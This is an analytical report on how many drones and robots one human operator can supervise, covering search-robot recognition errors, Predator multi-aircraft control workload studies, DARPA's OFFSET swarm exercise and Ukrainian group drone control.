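Of 37 pictures for a building on fire, about 25 would show the fire and 12 would be false alarms. An operator who knew there was only one fire could stop at the first good picture, but otherwise would have to look through all 37, and many of the correct ones would be near-duplicates.

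Every mission contained an incident, so the experiment does not show how many false alarms arise when nothing has happened. That may be the most important number for a patrol that seldom finds anything. A drone flying for six minutes at the simulated speed of 6 metres a second examines about 135 pictures. If the model wrongly reported 2 percent of them, five drones would send back about 13 false alarms per mission. The operator would write one sentence whether there were one drone or five, but would have more to check with five.

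Checking the returned pictures also cannot correct every mistake. In 5 of the 11 failed missions, the planner chose no place near the incident. The system shows the planned route before launch, so an alert operator might have noticed the gap. In the other 6, a drone flew over the incident but the model did not report it, so the operator had no report to check. Finding these incidents would require someone to look through the pictures the software rejected, which is the work the software was meant to save.

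Sautenkov and colleagues tested the system without human participants, so they did not measure how many drones an operator can supervise. They describe the effect on operators as a hypothesis for a later study. Five was simply the largest number of drones they simulated. The incidents were artificial, and the researchers set the thresholds using the same maps on which they tested the system, so the share of false alarms could be higher elsewhere.

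A five-drone mission took about nine minutes, including the time the models needed. If an operator spent five seconds on each of 37 pictures, checking them would take about three minutes per mission, or about 21 minutes per hour if the group flew one mission after another. With 45 usable minutes in each hour, one operator could check the pictures from two such groups, or ten drones. A study with operators would need to measure how long they spend on each picture and how many minutes of each hour are usable.

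If the software combined neighbouring pictures so that each mission produced only four reports, checking would take a little over two minutes an hour. The same person could then, in principle, check 20 groups, or 100 drones. These totals exclude the time spent inspecting routes before launch, switching between missions and responding to a real fire. Still, judging by these totals, combining reports, as Sautenkov and colleagues propose, could raise capacity far more than another improvement in flying.

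More drones might not be worth having, though. The average flight took 505 seconds with one drone and 363 with five. Sautenkov and colleagues fit the times with the formula

T(N) = 332 + 174/N

where T is the flight time in seconds and N is the number of drones. The fixed 332 seconds are mostly the journey to the area and back, which every drone has to make. A second drone saves 87 seconds, while a fifth saves only about 9. On a short mission like this, the drones run out of useful work to share long before the operator runs out of sentences to write.

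Recognition software lets one operator supervise more robots only if its reports are reliable enough that people don't need to inspect everything themselves, and few enough that they can properly inspect what they still need to check. Exercises can avoid this problem by putting machine-readable tags on the targets, but people trapped in damaged buildings don't carry such tags.

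## Military surveillance crews: aircraft that fly themselves and cameras that need watching

The Pittsburgh researchers separated driving from looking with simulated robots. The US Air Force began to make a similar split with real aircraft in 2005, when it gave one pilot several Predators to fly but kept a sensor operator for each aircraft's camera. A Predator could already follow a course once the pilot had entered it, so steering took little time, and the question was how many aircraft one pilot could supervise.

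### One pilot, four Predators

Test crews flew two Predators per pilot over southern Nevada on 12 and 13 September 2005 and four per pilot on the next two days, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. The system, called multi-aircraft control, became operational in March 2006 and was used on a mission over Iraq. Pilots trained during real missions, starting with one or two aircraft and moving up to three, with four planned by January 2007, according to Nellis Air Force Base's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*. Officers wanted more flights from each pilot. They also wanted more from each ground control station, which holds the crew's screens and controls, because the number of stations was limited.

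The station let the pilot attack a target with one Predator while the other three flew near fixed sites. The Air Force did not expect the pilot to fly four demanding missions at once. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities*, a general explains that sensor operators could handle simple tasks, such as monitoring a site, and the pilot could take over for an airstrike. Part of the gain therefore came from giving some of the pilot's work to sensor operators rather than to software.

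The arrangement did not become standard. In May 2009, General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, said the service flew one Predator with one crew from one station, and called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating" (SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants” Is U.S.A.F* (2009)). It is unclear when or why the Air Force stopped flying missions from the four-aircraft station. A workload study two years later suggests some likely reasons.

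### A model of the pilot's workload

In *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, McGrogan and Schneider (2011) of the Air Force Institute of Technology modelled a Predator pilot controlling one to four aircraft. They took the pilot's tasks from an earlier study of Predator crews, and ten experienced pilots from the North Dakota Air National Guard reviewed each task's duration, frequency and difficulty.

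| Phase | The pilot's work in the model |
|---|---|
| Changeover | Brief or be briefed by another pilot, and check the aircraft |
| Transit | Update the course from time to time |
| Quiet surveillance | Move the aircraft occasionally to keep the camera in position |
| Active surveillance | Control the aircraft continuously, for example to follow a vehicle or watch over troops in a firefight |
| Strike | Work through the steps of an attack |
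| Emergency | Deal continuously with a fault |

Radio calls and chat messages arrived at random times in every phase, most often during active surveillance and emergencies. Three-quarters of them were chat messages, and pilots could have half a dozen chat windows open.

The model scored each task by its demands on seeing, hearing, thinking, speaking and using the hands. It added a penalty when simultaneous tasks competed, following the multiple-resource theory that the Illinois researchers had tested. Repositioning an aircraft during quiet surveillance scored 13.4, but the score rose to 32.5 if the pilot also had to read a chat message, because both tasks are visual. During active surveillance, repositioning while three messages arrived scored 105.8, and the penalty made up more than two-thirds of that.

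McGrogan and Schneider based their overload threshold on pilots' experience. Pilots said that active surveillance with a single aircraft took all their attention and that they had to pass some messages to other crew members. In a simulated 12 hours of this work, the workload score stayed below 58.3 for 90 percent of the time, so the researchers set the threshold at 60. The threshold therefore marks the upper end of what pilots already found very hard, and nobody measured whether they made more mistakes above it.

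The table gives the share of a pilot's shift spent above the threshold.

| Aircraft per pilot | All in quiet surveillance | One in active surveillance for about 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 29.3% |

McGrogan and Schneider conclude that one pilot could supervise three aircraft if all of them stayed quiet, but only two if one became active for half an hour. Even two might be too many if the activity lasted longer. When one of two aircraft was in active surveillance and the other had an emergency, the workload never fell below the threshold.

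Averages over a whole shift understate how overloaded a pilot is during the busy period. In a three-hour shift, the half hour of active surveillance adds about 5 minutes of overload with one aircraft, 11 with two and 24 with three. If most of those minutes fall within that half hour, a pilot with three aircraft is overloaded for most of it. These figures are rough, because each seems to come from a single run of a model with random events.

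### What changes when a target moves

The Predator has the same autopilot in quiet and busy surveillance, but the pilot uses it differently. In quiet surveillance, the pilot moves waypoints with a trackball and keyboard. To follow a moving target, the pilot needs quicker and more precise control and switches to a stick and throttle, despite a delay of a couple of seconds before seeing the aircraft respond. The busy phase therefore brings back handling tasks and adds judgment tasks. Software that kept the aircraft in position behind a moving vehicle might let the pilot supervise more aircraft, but a better autopilot for straight routes would not.

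Communication would still be a problem. When McGrogan and Schneider removed all messages from a simulation with four aircraft, the gap between average and peak workload fell from 803 points to 204. Many messages concern what the camera shows or what the troops on the ground need, so automating the flying would not remove them. In *Modeling Pilot Workload for Multi-Aircraft Control of an Unmanned Aircraft System*, a presentation of the same work, Colombi (2011) concludes that automation does not necessarily reduce peak workload. That is plausible, but the model did not include a more automated Predator for comparison.

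The highest peaks are also artificial, because in the model the pilot does every task the moment it arises, whereas a real pilot would leave a routine message until later. But the model doesn't count watching the screens and planning ahead as work, so it probably overstates how much spare time there is for another aircraft. McGrogan and Schneider could check the model only against experience with one aircraft, so their results for two to four are extrapolations.

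The plans for multi-aircraft control that McGrogan and Schneider worked from allowed a pilot only one aircraft during a strike, even though a strike scored lower for workload than active surveillance. Any divided attention was considered an unacceptable risk when a weapon could kill civilians or friendly troops. This limit was stricter than the 2006 arrangement, in which a pilot could attack with one Predator while responsible for three others.

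Changing pilots takes time too. A pilot needs about 9 minutes to take over an aircraft, 8 to check its systems and 7 to hand it to the next pilot. Doing this for four aircraft in turn takes 96 minutes, more than half of a typical shift of 150 to 180 minutes. Pilots could shorten the briefings if all four aircraft were working on the same operation, but aircraft in different places need separate ones.

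### Fewer pilots, but nearly as many people

If the number of aircraft one pilot can supervise depends on the phase of the mission, a squadron has to plan for needing more pilots at some points in a shift than at others. Suppose it has 12 Predators in the air, one pilot can supervise three quiet ones, and each busy one needs its own pilot. The squadron needs four pilots when all 12 are quiet, six when three are busy and eight when six are busy. It can't staff for the average number of busy aircraft, because several targets may start moving at once.

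The prototype station therefore had a second pilot's seat, so that an on-call pilot could take over some of the aircraft. In an emergency there would be no time for the usual briefing, but McGrogan and Schneider expected the on-call pilot to be able to keep an aircraft safe without knowing the details of its mission or which friendly units were involved.

In a separate simulation, the Air Force needed 45 percent fewer pilots with two aircraft per pilot, 60 percent fewer with three and 67 percent fewer with four. The simulation did not account for workload limits, so the larger savings may not be achievable. Most of the reduction comes from adding the second aircraft, which also adds least to the risk of overload.

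The saving in total staff is much smaller. Each Predator kept its own sensor operator and mission intelligence coordinator, who deals with the intelligence units that want the pictures. Four aircraft need 12 people on duty with a pilot each and nine with one shared pilot, so removing three-quarters of the pilots removes only a quarter of the crew. Analysts outside the crew also receive as much video as before.

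GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a June 2020 report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the Air Force was short of both pilots and sensor operators. If the Air Force had flown more aircraft with the pilots it saved, it would have needed even more sensor operators.

### Three Reapers for half an hour

The Air Force planned to retire the Predator in March 2018 and use only the larger Reaper, according to Air Force Reserve Command. One crew per aircraft was still the norm for the Reaper when Givens described an Air Force Special Operations Command plan to change that in *Understanding AFSOC’s Adaptive Airborne Enterprise*.

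On 6 December 2023, one pilot and one sensor operator flew three Reapers for about 30 minutes. Predator crews had already operated several remote aircraft from a single point in 2005, although Air Force Special Operations Command described the 2023 test in a photo caption as the first attempt to do so. The 2023 test did go further by making one sensor operator responsible for all three aircraft.

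Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the crew changed where the aircraft circled and made a climb and a descent, while ordinary ground stations handled take-off and landing. The crew also operated the cameras to imitate a typical surveillance mission. The test showed that the new control system worked, but half an hour of basic maneuvers can't show whether two people could follow moving targets with three aircraft. The commander, Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, said in 2023 that keeping a single Reaper on patrol took more than 150 people, so even a large cut in pilots would reduce the total only slightly.

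The Air Force now wants a cheaper aircraft to do much of the Reaper's work. McDonald (2026) reports in *USAF moves to accelerate massed modular aircraft development* that Reaper losses in the Iran war have sped up the effort. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office seeking designs, lists as a secondary requirement that one operator be able to control many aircraft. It aims to have the first 20 aircraft ready by fiscal 2031, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

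### Experienced operators with one, two and three cameras

Porat and colleagues tested camera monitoring, which the Predator model did not include. All the participants in their four simulator studies had years of military experience, so lack of training is a less likely explanation for the limits they found.

The first study, in which operators could monitor the health of about 15 drones, also shows how much the number one operator can supervise depends on the display and the exact task. Five operators first compared each drone's readings with a paper checklist, which took five minutes per drone, and they found even five drones exhausting. Once software marked abnormal readings and showed all the drones together, the same operators noticed most faults in about five seconds.

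Porat and colleagues then added graphs of how each reading had changed over time. Operators had needed 13 minutes on average to find the cause of a fault, and with the graphs they nearly always found it in under five. But they also spent more time investigating faults, which left less time for the rest of the fleet, so they could supervise only up to 10 drones.

The second study tested how ten operators used drone cameras. In one task, they tracked a vehicle through a city with either one drone or a linked pair, in which the second drone positioned itself according to the first. Operators kept the vehicle locked on camera 42 percent of the time with the pair and 31 percent with one drone. Many used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up. The second drone helped because it showed the same scene from another position and did not need separate control.

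The other task used three drones to guard a building with several entrances, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each session lasted only four minutes, and its eight events never coincided. Seven of the ten operators gave up before the end, and the other three had only some success. The drones' navigation was as automated as in the tracking task, but operators, who had already found two video sources difficult, said they struggled to take in video from three separate places.

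In the third study, one operator did manage three drones when all three watched the same building. The operator had tools such as one that moved a camera automatically through a list of points. The operator missed 3 percent of the vehicles entering or leaving. A team of three people, each with one drone and no such tools, missed 1 percent but much more often reported the same vehicle twice (25 percent, compared with 8 percent for the single operator). With four drones, single operators felt lost, and some ignored one of the video feeds.

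Porat and colleagues conclude that one person does better than a team when the cameras cover related scenes, and worse when they do not. The first claim fits their results with two drones, where a single operator with the tools did about as well as a team of two and produced fewer duplicate reports. The second claim is less certain because no team tried the mission with three separate places. The tools and the task also changed between the second and third studies, so overlap between the camera views may explain only part of the improvement.

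The fourth study also separated driving from observing, but used a slow ground vehicle that patrolled a border fence. Six people took part in the arrangement with a driver and an observer, and three took part in the other two arrangements.

| | Driver and observer, one vehicle | One person doing both, one vehicle | One person only observing, five vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles missed | 3% | 6% | 4% |
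| Hazards on the fence missed | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Time to identify a fence hazard (seconds) | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |

A person who only watched the cameras on five vehicles was more accurate than a person who both drove and watched one vehicle. So watching video doesn't always limit an operator to two or three cameras, though checking a fence for hazards at 7 kilometres an hour probably takes less continuous attention than following a car through a city. Unless software does the driving, five vehicles still need five drivers. With one person watching all five, that makes six people, instead of ten if each vehicle had its own driver and watcher.

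Together, the Predator model and these studies suggest that the number of aircraft one operator can supervise can change during a mission even if the aircraft's autonomy doesn't. Neither source tests this directly, because McGrogan and Schneider varied the mission phase only in a model, and Porat and colleagues changed the displays and sometimes the operators along with the task. A better test would have the same operators supervise the same type of drone as a quiet mission turns busy, and repeat this with different numbers of aircraft.

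Porat and colleagues nevertheless recommend a flexible ratio. An operator would normally control two drones, take a third when necessary, and supervise up to six if the areas they cover are related.

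## More than 100 robots under one commander: the 2021 OFFSET field exercise

The final field exercise of OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a program of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, took place in November 2021 at a mock town on the US Army's Fort Campbell. Single commanders each directed dozens of small drones and ground robots, and on one shift more than 100 over two hours. Experienced operators in the surveillance studies, by comparison, struggled to follow three drones that filmed three separate places. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of two commanders from one of the two teams, and they answer the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with "Yes!"

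The 2021 OFFSET field exercise is the strongest evidence so far that one person can supervise a very large fleet. The commanders gave most of their orders to groups rather than to single vehicles, and software did almost all of the observing.

### Calling a play

The group orders in OFFSET are plays. A play is a named, prepared group behavior, such as surveying a building, that an operator starts with one command and can adjust. The name comes from team sports, where a coach calls a play and the players already know their parts.

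*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) divides a play called "Overfly target" into takeoff, flight to the target through a series of waypoints, and photographing the target. The operator can order the whole play, one of its stages or a single waypoint. Miller distinguishes how much of a task an order covers, how many vehicles and other resources the software may use, and how far it may act without approval. A designer who has chosen between management by consent and management by exception still has to decide whether an order goes to one drone or twenty.

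Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested plays, or prepared behaviors, in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against a team of the same size. In one experiment, where the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive, people won more often and finished sooner when the interface included plays. In another, people did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although this raised their workload slightly. With waypoints, they could step in by hand when a play did not suit the situation.

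Another experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how much of a task one order could cover and whether the order could go to several robots. Flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots, but not with eight. The opponent's team also doubled, so either the extra robots to command or the extra opponents to respond to could explain the result. Either way, being able to call plays did not let people supervise every number of robots equally well.

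In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) studied plays in a task that involved more visual searching. Six pairs of people shared a pool of simulated drones and searched two neighboring areas for important targets, tracked military vehicles, marked civilian ones and answered chat messages. They controlled the drones by hand, with tools for managing the cameras, or with plays that controlled both flight and camera, for example to watch a road. Plays gave the best accuracy and the highest overall score. The participants were young men who played video games for at least ten hours a week. Because they worked in pairs, the study doesn't show how many drones one person can supervise. The paper also cites three earlier studies, including Fern and Shively (2009), in which plays improved performance and workload compared with manual control or automation of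 one drone at a time.

### How one order reaches many vehicles

The CCAST team, which Adams and colleagues studied, included the contractor Raytheon BBN, Oregon State University and the research company SIFT. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the team designed its system for one operator and up to 250 vehicles, and reached for that scale by choosing inexpensive vehicles that cost about $750 to $3,900 each.

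The commander worked in a room with no view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. To survey the outside of a building, the commander pointed a hand controller at it and chose "Surveil" from a menu. A central program called the dispatcher then selected suitable vehicles near the building. This order required a set number of drones with forward-facing cameras and one with a downward-facing camera.

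The dispatcher sent the order over a mobile network. Each drone planned its own route, climbed above the rooftops and came down to scan the walls. Their findings appeared on the commander's model of the town. If a drone's battery ran low, another could take its place without a new order. Drones that had finished flew back to the launch area, while ground robots waited where they were.

Giving an order takes the commander about the same effort whether the dispatcher selects three drones or thirty, because the commander specifies a place and a behavior, not which vehicles to use. On 16 November, one commander issued a single order meant for nearly 60 vehicles. Prepared mission plans saved even more effort. The plan used at the start of that day's shift contained eight such orders, and the commander launched many vehicles within seconds of loading it.

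At an earlier OFFSET exercise, researchers tried another control method that doesn't require the user to select vehicles. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the user marks regions of interest on a tablet, and the vehicles communicate to divide their time among those regions. The researchers expected this to spare the user from managing each vehicle, but had not yet measured the user's mental load.

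Some work still grows with the fleet, because any vehicle can get stuck, lose contact or need a rescue. Suppose a commander gives 20 group orders an hour and each takes a minute. The orders take 20 minutes, however many vehicles carry them out. If the commander has 45 usable minutes in the hour, 25 remain for vehicles in trouble. That is enough to supervise 100 vehicles if each needs an average of 15 seconds of attention an hour, but only 25 if each needs a full minute. In this illustrative example, group orders remove only part of the commander's work, and the number of vehicles the commander can supervise then depends on how reliable each one is.

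Group orders also save effort only if the commander can leave the choice of vehicles to the dispatcher. Commanders sometimes had to select vehicles one by one. If each choice takes 10 seconds, selecting 30 vehicles takes five minutes. One commander said this work was tedious and error-prone, and left no attention for higher-level tasks.

### Measuring the commanders' workload

Each commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate how hard the commander was thinking, listening, speaking and moving. It combined the estimates with a figure for visual workload into a score from 0 to 100. Adams and colleagues counted a score of 60 or more as overload. This threshold is not comparable to the threshold of 60 in the model of Predator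 pilots, because that model's scores could go well above 100.

Over 12 shifts, the software produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377 (3.1 percent) reached 60, equivalent to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues report 3.2 percent, apparently because they divided by the 11,804 estimates below 60 instead of the total. The commanders also rated themselves about every ten minutes. Their ratings averaged 33 on a scale of 100, below the software's average of 47.

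Visual workload is the weakest part of the measurement. No eye tracker fitted the headset, so Adams and colleagues used a constant taken from a model of people supervising one simulated aircraft. The visual score therefore could not rise when a commander had more vehicles to look at, although that is the effect one would most expect from a larger fleet. One of the commanders considered vision the largest part of the workload.

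The noise meter often failed, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values around the average. They also had no speech data for several shifts. Stress probably made some scores too high, because it raises the heart rate and the software counted that as physical effort. The scores had errors in both directions, so they are more useful for finding a commander's busiest moments than for measuring exactly how much of the time the commander was too busy.

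The overall percentage also includes a good deal of waiting. On 17 November, network failures kept nearly all the vehicles on the ground for much of the first hour. During the busiest part of the previous day's shift, when the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles as possible moving for visitors, 16 percent of the estimates reached 60.

### More vehicles did not mean more overload

The table compares the number of vehicles available on each shift with the percentage of estimates at or above 60, calculated from the published counts. A and B are the two commanders.

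| Shift | Commander | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Overloaded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, 13:00 | A | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11 Nov, 15:00 | A | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11 Nov, 16:30 | B | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 11 Nov, 18:00 | A | 0 | 17, later 93 | 0% |
| 12 Nov, 08:30 | B | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13 Nov, 14:30 | A | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14 Nov, 08:00 | A | 93 | Up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16 Nov, 10:00 | B | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
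| 17 Nov, 12:00 | B | Up to 118 | Up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17 Nov, 14:00 | A | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 Nov, 10:00 | B | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 Nov, 13:30 | A and B (only A measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

Overload had no clear connection with fleet size. Commander A had the highest share of overload estimates with only 26 simulated vehicles, and one of the lowest with more than 90 real ones. This would be expected if giving an order takes about the same effort however many vehicles carry it out. But the shifts also differed in mission, weather and technical problems, and the constant for vision could have hidden an effect of fleet size. Overload also differed between the commanders, with B overloaded in 4.8 percent of estimates and A in 1.7 percent.

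Two people shared the work in the last row, so it is a poor guide to what one person can do. Each took half of the team's area, and B also ran the mission plan. A found the shift easier than usual. B found it harder, partly because of the need to coordinate with A, though nobody measured B's workload.

The causes of overload are more informative than the totals. Adams and colleagues describe these episodes from B's shifts:

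| Time | What the commander was doing |
|---|---|
| 16 Nov, 10:00–10:05 | Giving orders to free vehicles that had blocked each other after a mass launch, and sending out more |
| 16 Nov, 10:07 (highest score of the exercise, 70.2) | Finding out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether returning ones had finished or been hit |
| 16 Nov, 10:20–10:25 | Sending out larger groups, which caused new blockages |
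| 16 Nov, 10:43–10:46 | Working out how many vehicles were active, hit or in need of batteries |
| 17 Nov, 12:44–12:48 (longest episode, 4 minutes 15 seconds) | Creating orders while the system kept failing |
| 17 Nov, 13:46–13:47 | Finding out why ground robots were not responding, while talking to the team leader |

"Hit" here means that a simulated enemy had disabled the vehicle. Most of these episodes involved finding out what had happened to vehicles or getting them moving again. An order to a group is quick to give, but if 20 of its 60 vehicles stop, the commander has to find out which ones and why. Vehicles resolved many blockages by themselves. On an ordinary day the commander would have waited for that, but with visitors watching, B stepped in early.

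The longest overload came when the system had only 30 simulated vehicles. Half an hour later, B had more than 100 simulated vehicles under orders at once, and the scores rose but mostly stayed below 60. The contrast supports group orders, but with a large reservation. The simulated vehicles never blocked each other, and none crashed, whereas several real drones fell in strong wind later in that shift. The simulated vehicles therefore caused much less of the work that had overloaded B the day before.

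A's account suggests that trust in the dispatcher is another condition. On shifts that mixed real and simulated vehicles, the dispatcher could assign either kind to an order. When the team wanted only simulated drones to launch, A had to select them by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. A also described sending orders when the displayed vehicle positions were at least half a minute old. In both cases the vehicles were as autonomous as before, but the commander could no longer rely on the automation that made group orders quick.

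### What the commander did not have to do

The commander had to identify very little. Printed square codes called AprilTags, placed on walls, boxes and the ground, represented hostile fighters, civilians, explosives and pieces of intelligence. When a vehicle's camera read a code, software looked up its meaning and put the matching icon on the commander's map. Some tags also had Bluetooth beacons, so that a vehicle could "secure" an enemy by coming close enough with the right simulated equipment.

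This removed the work that had still limited the search-robot operators after software took over the driving. Suppose each of 100 vehicles reported one uncertain sighting every ten minutes, and the commander needed ten seconds to judge each picture. Judging them all would take 100 minutes every hour, before the commander gave any orders. Even one sighting per vehicle every half hour would take 33 minutes. The commander spends none of this time on a tag that software reads correctly, but still has to decide what to do about it.

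Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software would make more mistakes and might increase the workload. Live video would not easily solve this. The team tried it at earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, the network had too little capacity and vehicles often lost contact. Indoors, vehicles had no connection at all.

Other people made some of the remaining decisions. Team members prepared the mission plans beforehand and could test them in a simulator. During a shift, another team member told the commander which plan and orders to issue, such as an order to survey a particular building. The commander still made many decisions, such as how to respond to new information and when to intervene, but did not set all the mission's priorities alone.

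One person commanded the 100 vehicles, but a crew was also needed to keep them running. The drones flew for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, and people replaced the batteries by hand. Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field. The scenario disabled so many drones that someone had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to reactivate them.

Both commanders had helped to develop the system. They had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues explain that they had to use team members because of cost, safety and the unfinished technology. Testing team members is a reasonable way to find out what an expert can do, but it doesn't show how long a soldier or firefighter would need to reach the same level.

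On 16 November, B deployed 103 different vehicles during the shift, but they were not all working at the same time. Between 73 and 91 of them were real, because the team had 91 real vehicles that day and added 30 simulated ones. On the shift with the two commanders, the total was 110.

The evidence supports a qualified "Yes!" An expert commander with a support crew can launch and redirect about 100 cheap vehicles over a shift, if the vehicles find their own way and software can identify what their sensors detect. That is still far more vehicles than anyone could steer, or direct one destination at a time. It doesn't establish an operator capacity of 100, because capacity depends on mission performance. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but they do not count the tags found and missed or compare results between fleet sizes, so 50 vehicles might have done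 as well.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes the other team's goal of having one operator command more than 150 vehicles at the exercise, and the same gap affects that goal.

### Performance as the fleet grows

Two experiments from 2026 did vary the number of drones and measure performance, though only in simulation. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied changes in the number of drones, like those at Fort Campbell whenever a wave of vehicles launched or the enemy disabled one. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones flying together. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to name its color and rate the workload.

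When the number dropped by two, people tended to report more workload than when it had always been at the lower level. When it rose by two or four, they tended to report less. Hunt and colleagues suggest that effort lingers after a decrease and that a gradual increase lets people adapt. A simpler possibility is that people adjust their previous rating by too little. With changes of eight or more, the effect on ratings faded, but people became less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues see this as support for their prediction about sudden changes, although they had predicted that larger changes would shift workload more.

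The task tested only whether people could keep track of individual drones, which a commander who gives orders to groups should seldom need to do. Hunt and colleagues point out that, in practice, software could do most of this monitoring.

*FleetScape* is closer to the OFFSET interface. Its six expert pilots also worked over a three-dimensional model of a city, but they gave orders to individual drones. The drones inspected five buildings automatically. The pilots launched the drones, changed their routes and took manual control when one lost its satellite position. Each pilot had seven minutes with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The totals in the table are the averages per drone multiplied by the number of drones.

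| Drones | Points inspected per drone | Total points inspected (of 532) | Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | Workload (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.6 | 198 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 38.2 | 382 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 32.1 | 482 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 6.3 |

The 15-drone fleet inspected the most points in total, but fewer per drone than the five-drone fleet. Some of this decline occurred because the site had only 532 points to inspect, while 15 drones working at the five-drone fleet's rate would have inspected 594. With 532 points, even a perfect pilot could not have averaged more than 35.5 per drone. Pilot overload may also explain part of the decline, but a larger site might have shown that the third group of five drones contributed more.

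Awareness of drone status, including faults and collision warnings, fell mostly between 5 and 10 drones and hardly changed after that. The researchers put the practical range at 5 to 10, which fits the workload ratings and the pilots' comments. One pilot said that 5 was comfortable and 10 was pushing it, and would fly 15 only in a simulator. The range is only a rough guide because there were just six participants and their results differed widely.

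The drones navigated by themselves in every session, but satellite faults rose in proportion to the size of the fleet, so each extra drone meant more work for the pilot. With 15 drones, pilots stopped improving routes and mostly responded to alerts. Two of them asked for a way to group drones, for instance by building, and control each group as a unit. Grouping would make routine orders quicker, as it did in OFFSET. But the researchers warn that drones in the same group can be in different states. One may have lost its position while another is low on battery, so a pilot who sees only the group still has to find the drone that needs help.

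## One operator and several drones in current military use

The commanders at Fort Campbell faced a simulated enemy and had a support crew nearby. In Ukraine, where the army is short of people and Russian forces jam radio and satellite signals, one person also runs several drones at once, but in much smaller groups. Reports of combat use describe groups of up to eight, while larger numbers come from tests or plans. Most cheap military drones still need one operator each, as Richard Drake notes in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI.

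### Cargo drones that leave one after another

In November 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine described a group control system for drones that deliver cargo to the front. Software plans the routes, and the operator flies only the last few minutes by hand. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, so jamming the satellite signal does not throw them off course. They all appear in one interface, where the operator can switch between them with a click. The ministry is expanding the system with Brave1, the country's defence innovation cluster.

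The Da Vinci Wolves battalion was among the first units to use the system regularly, and its deliveries doubled within a month. The ministry did not say how many drones each operator ran, and the doubling does not mean that the number rose from one to two. The battalion may also have received more drones, lost fewer of them or had better weather. Still, the number of deliveries is a better measure of useful work than the number of drones, because it excludes drones that crash on the way.

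A regional recruitment office said the system also reduces operators' workload, according to InternetUA's *Групове керування дронами* (2026). That is plausible for a single delivery, but the office gave no measurement, and an operator who makes twice as many deliveries may be as busy as before.

Cargo flights suit this kind of control because they require little judgment. The operator has to find the drop point and decide whether the drone can deliver there safely, but does not have to decide whether a vehicle belongs to the enemy.

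### How a manual last stage limits the operator

Ukrainian bomber drones work in a similar way. *One pilot, five bombers*, published by Euromaidan Press in August 2026, reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, uses route-planning software to assign up to five heavy bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike. In a mass raid, every drone would normally need its own pilot for the whole trip, and a target can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes' flight each way.

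Suppose a bomber flies for 25 minutes, needs 4 minutes of manual control, flies back for 25 minutes and spends 6 minutes on the ground getting a new battery and new bombs. It makes one trip an hour and needs the pilot for 4 minutes of it. A pilot with 45 usable minutes an hour could manage 11 bombers. The next table repeats the calculation for closer targets.

| Flight each way (minutes) | Trips per drone each hour | Pilot's time per drone (minutes per hour) | Most drones per pilot | Most strikes per hour |
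|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 4 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 3.8 | 11.3 |

The drones are equally autonomous in every row, but a pilot can run three times as many when the target is 25 minutes away as when it is 5 minutes away. The number of strikes stays the same because each one takes 4 minutes of the pilot's time. Slower drones would also let a pilot run more of them without adding any strikes. A figure such as "five bombers per pilot" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the flight time.

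On these assumptions, five bombers would occupy the pilot for only 20 minutes an hour, so the manual stage probably doesn't limit Lasar's Group to five. The unit may not have enough bombers or launch crews for more, or it may want the pilot to have spare time to help a drone in trouble.

The manual stage limits how many drones can arrive together. If five bombers reach their targets at the same moment and each needs 4 minutes, the last one waits 16 minutes, using up its battery where the enemy may be able to shoot at it. If they took off a minute apart, the last one would still wait 12 minutes. Gaps of 4 minutes would remove the queue but spread the arrivals over 16 minutes. Arriving one at a time does little harm when drones carry supplies, but it undermines an attack meant to overwhelm air defences, because the defenders have time to deal with each drone separately.

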